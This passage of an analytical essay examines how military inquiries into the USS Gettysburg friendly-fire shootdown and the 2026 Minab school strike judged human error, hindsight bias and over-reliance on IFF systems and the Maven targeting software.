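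The finding that the captain could have understood and reduced the ship's weaknesses is less vulnerable to hindsight bias. The equipment had been failing for weeks, and the ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A blinded reviewer with records only up to the day before the firing could have concluded that the watch needed a warning about the IFF system and a backup way to identify returning jets. The captain also told investigators that he had been surprised when the strike group reassigned strike jets to air defence and had called his superiors about it, so he had some reason to expect more friendly aircraft in the air than originally planned. The failure to reduce the ship's weaknesses in those weeks would have been as serious if both missiles had missed.

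Part of that fault also lay outside the ship. Eyer claimed that the cruiser's software arrived with flaws that nobody had disclosed to the crew. A senior Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed seems inconsistent with its own account of an IFF malfunction. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the report, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

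### Whether the Navy judged the hit and the miss alike

The two shots allow a rare comparison because the same ship fired both within about a minute and only one destroyed a jet. Graders in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments treated a near miss much like a success, but the Navy did not. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown and the near miss to the same three failings. Investigators also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. They judged the shot that did no damage more harshly, which was reasonable because there was more evidence of a mistake by then. Air Force Times describes a radio call of "Stop shooting at us", but nobody on the admiral's staff ordered the ships to cease fire for almost five minutes.

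The wording of the main verdict is less certain. TWZ quotes the investigators as calling "the decision to shoot" wrong, while a Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online has "the decisions to shoot". The plural would condemn both shots in the same words, but the singular could refer only to the one that hit.

Investigators came closest to ignoring the outcome when they judged the two aircrews. They found that the first crew was right to eject and that the second would also have been justified in ejecting, even though that crew saved the jet by staying in it.

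The comparison has limits. One inquiry covered both shots, so its members knew about the hit when they judged the miss. Central Command's first announcement mentioned only the jet the ship had shot down, and nobody can say how thoroughly the Navy would have investigated if both missiles had missed. The Navy also kept the individual punishments secret, so outsiders can't see whether they differed. Accounts of the captain's departure about a month later disagree. TWZ says the Navy relieved and replaced him, The Washington Times says his standard two-year tour had ended, and Eyer says the Navy did not relieve him for cause but that his career was over.

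The Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system and started 15 training initiatives. It would not say whom it had punished, and a senior officer told reporters that he felt no obligation to publish the results "to the world". Unauthorised accounts of the incident appeared on social media. Investigators said this was because the aviators saw no action to prevent a repeat and accountability seemed to be lacking. The aviators had survived the kind of unexplained decision that Royster had in mind when he wrote about trust in leaders.

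### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. The public knows of its findings only through officials who spoke anonymously to reporters, so any judgement of the inquiry must be provisional.

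Officials say that in April investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which carried out the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, based on a CNN report, says that by early July the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. In mid-October the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, while officials told reporters that it had been nearly complete for months and that advisers to Hegseth intended to hold it back until after the November elections. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contain measures to force its release.

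Little has been published. Palantir, which makes Maven, has issued a denial, and a fact-finding mission has reported to the UN Human Rights Council. Hindustan Times quotes the mission's finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That finding applies a legal standard to the strike as a whole and does not establish which officer relied unreasonably on which machine.

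Press reports broadly agree that the error began in the American target database, which still listed the school's site as military. The land had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the target database. People made the error years before the war, in a database that dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.

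Later reports also describe the software's role. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, the wrong label passed through Maven and then past intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, all of whom were highly confident in it. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denied responsibility for the data and for spotting weaknesses in it, and said there was no evidence that its software was to blame.

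The accounts are compatible, because people could have over-relied on Maven even if it worked properly, by expecting a check that it did not perform. To grade an officer who approved the target, a reviewer would need to know whether the screen showed the age of the label and what the command had told staff about Maven's checks. If training or briefings had led officers to believe that Maven caught stale data, most of the fault would lie with whoever told them so, but if they had simply assumed it, the fault would be theirs.

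According to Bloomberg, Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This doesn't necessarily mean Maven should have had them already. American courts generally refuse to accept later repairs as proof of negligence, partly because people learn from accidents and partly because accepting them would discourage repairs. The same caution applies to the Navy's $55 million.

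### Which warnings counted

Reviewers of the Minab strike can choose among several warnings, and each suggests that a different person was at fault. The 2019 note stands out most, but if it sat in a tool that the targeting staff didn't use, they did not know about it and may have had no practical way to find it. In that case, it counts mainly against the people who left the databases unconnected. The note also became important only after the strike, when investigators looked up that one school. Nobody has reported how many other targets had similar notes that would have proved trivial.

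The satellite images are stronger evidence against the people who approved the target, because checking them did not require knowing that this site was special. Suppose checking recent imagery took ten minutes per target. Checking 1,000 targets would then take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for twenty analysts. Bloomberg's sources say planners had a matter of days to assess more than 1,000 targets, which would have been enough at that rate. The real check may take much longer, and recent images may not have been available for every site. But this argument depends on what planners could have done for the whole list, so it would be just as strong if the school had been empty that day.

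CNN's sources describe a more serious failing, in which senior commanders ignored warnings about outdated intelligence on potential targets for the sake of "expediency". If that is true, the commanders knowingly took the risk. Reviewers could fault them without considering the result, although they would have to weigh the military value of speed on the first day of a war. The ruling behind the Rendulic rule would protect a commander who honestly misread the situation, but it would give little protection to one who had been told the information was unreliable and did not ask how unreliable.

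Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had reportedly shrunk from ten people to one and had not reviewed the site. There was reportedly also an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but according to The Decoder it was unclear whether anyone had used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the project that became Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. This standard is fair if it applies to every target on the list, including those whose old labels turned out to be correct.

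### Acceptances that ended well

The last row of the table has no famous inquiry. The Gettysburg's strike group shot down four Houthi weapons around the time of the friendly fire, and the Navy presented those engagements as successes. Some of those decisions may have relied on the same faulty IFF system and untested assumptions as the friendly fire. The Navy's December 2025 release covered four incidents, all of which ended in a collision or the loss of an aircraft. In February 2024, also in the Red Sea, a German warship mistakenly fired on an American drone, and its missiles failed to reach the drone only because of a technical malfunction.

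This selection affects what investigators can conclude about causes. After a disaster, they list conditions such as tired crews, faulty equipment and too much trust in the screen, but these may be almost as common on nights when nothing goes wrong. The Navy's own account suggests this, since more than 30 of its warships had taken part in the fighting and the IFF fault was widespread, yet the shootdown of a friendly jet was exceptional. The fault may have been necessary for the accident, but something else had to go wrong. To find out what, the Navy would have to compare the Gettysburg with ships that had the same fault and held their fire.

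Findings of over-reliance have the same problem. An inquiry that begins with a wrong acceptance will usually find, correctly, that somebody trusted the machine too much, but it can't show how often that happens. The Defense Science Board's review of Patriot is a partial exception, since it considered the two shootdowns alongside the nine engagements of real missiles. But nobody seems to have asked whether the crews had judged those nine tracks carefully or merely believed a label that happened to be right.

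For Minab, the Pentagon could draw a random sample from the 1,000 or so targets struck on the first day and check each label against recent imagery and any notes held in other systems. If none of 100 sampled targets had a stale label, the true rate would probably be below 3 percent, by a standard statistical rule, so up to about 30 targets on the full list could still be wrongly labelled. If ten of the 100 had stale labels, the school would no longer look like an isolated mistake, and reviewers would have found cases where officers accepted a stale label and happened to avoid a disaster, which no disaster inquiry would examine. Sampling the targets that planners removed before the war could also identify officers who questioned an old label and stopped a strike.
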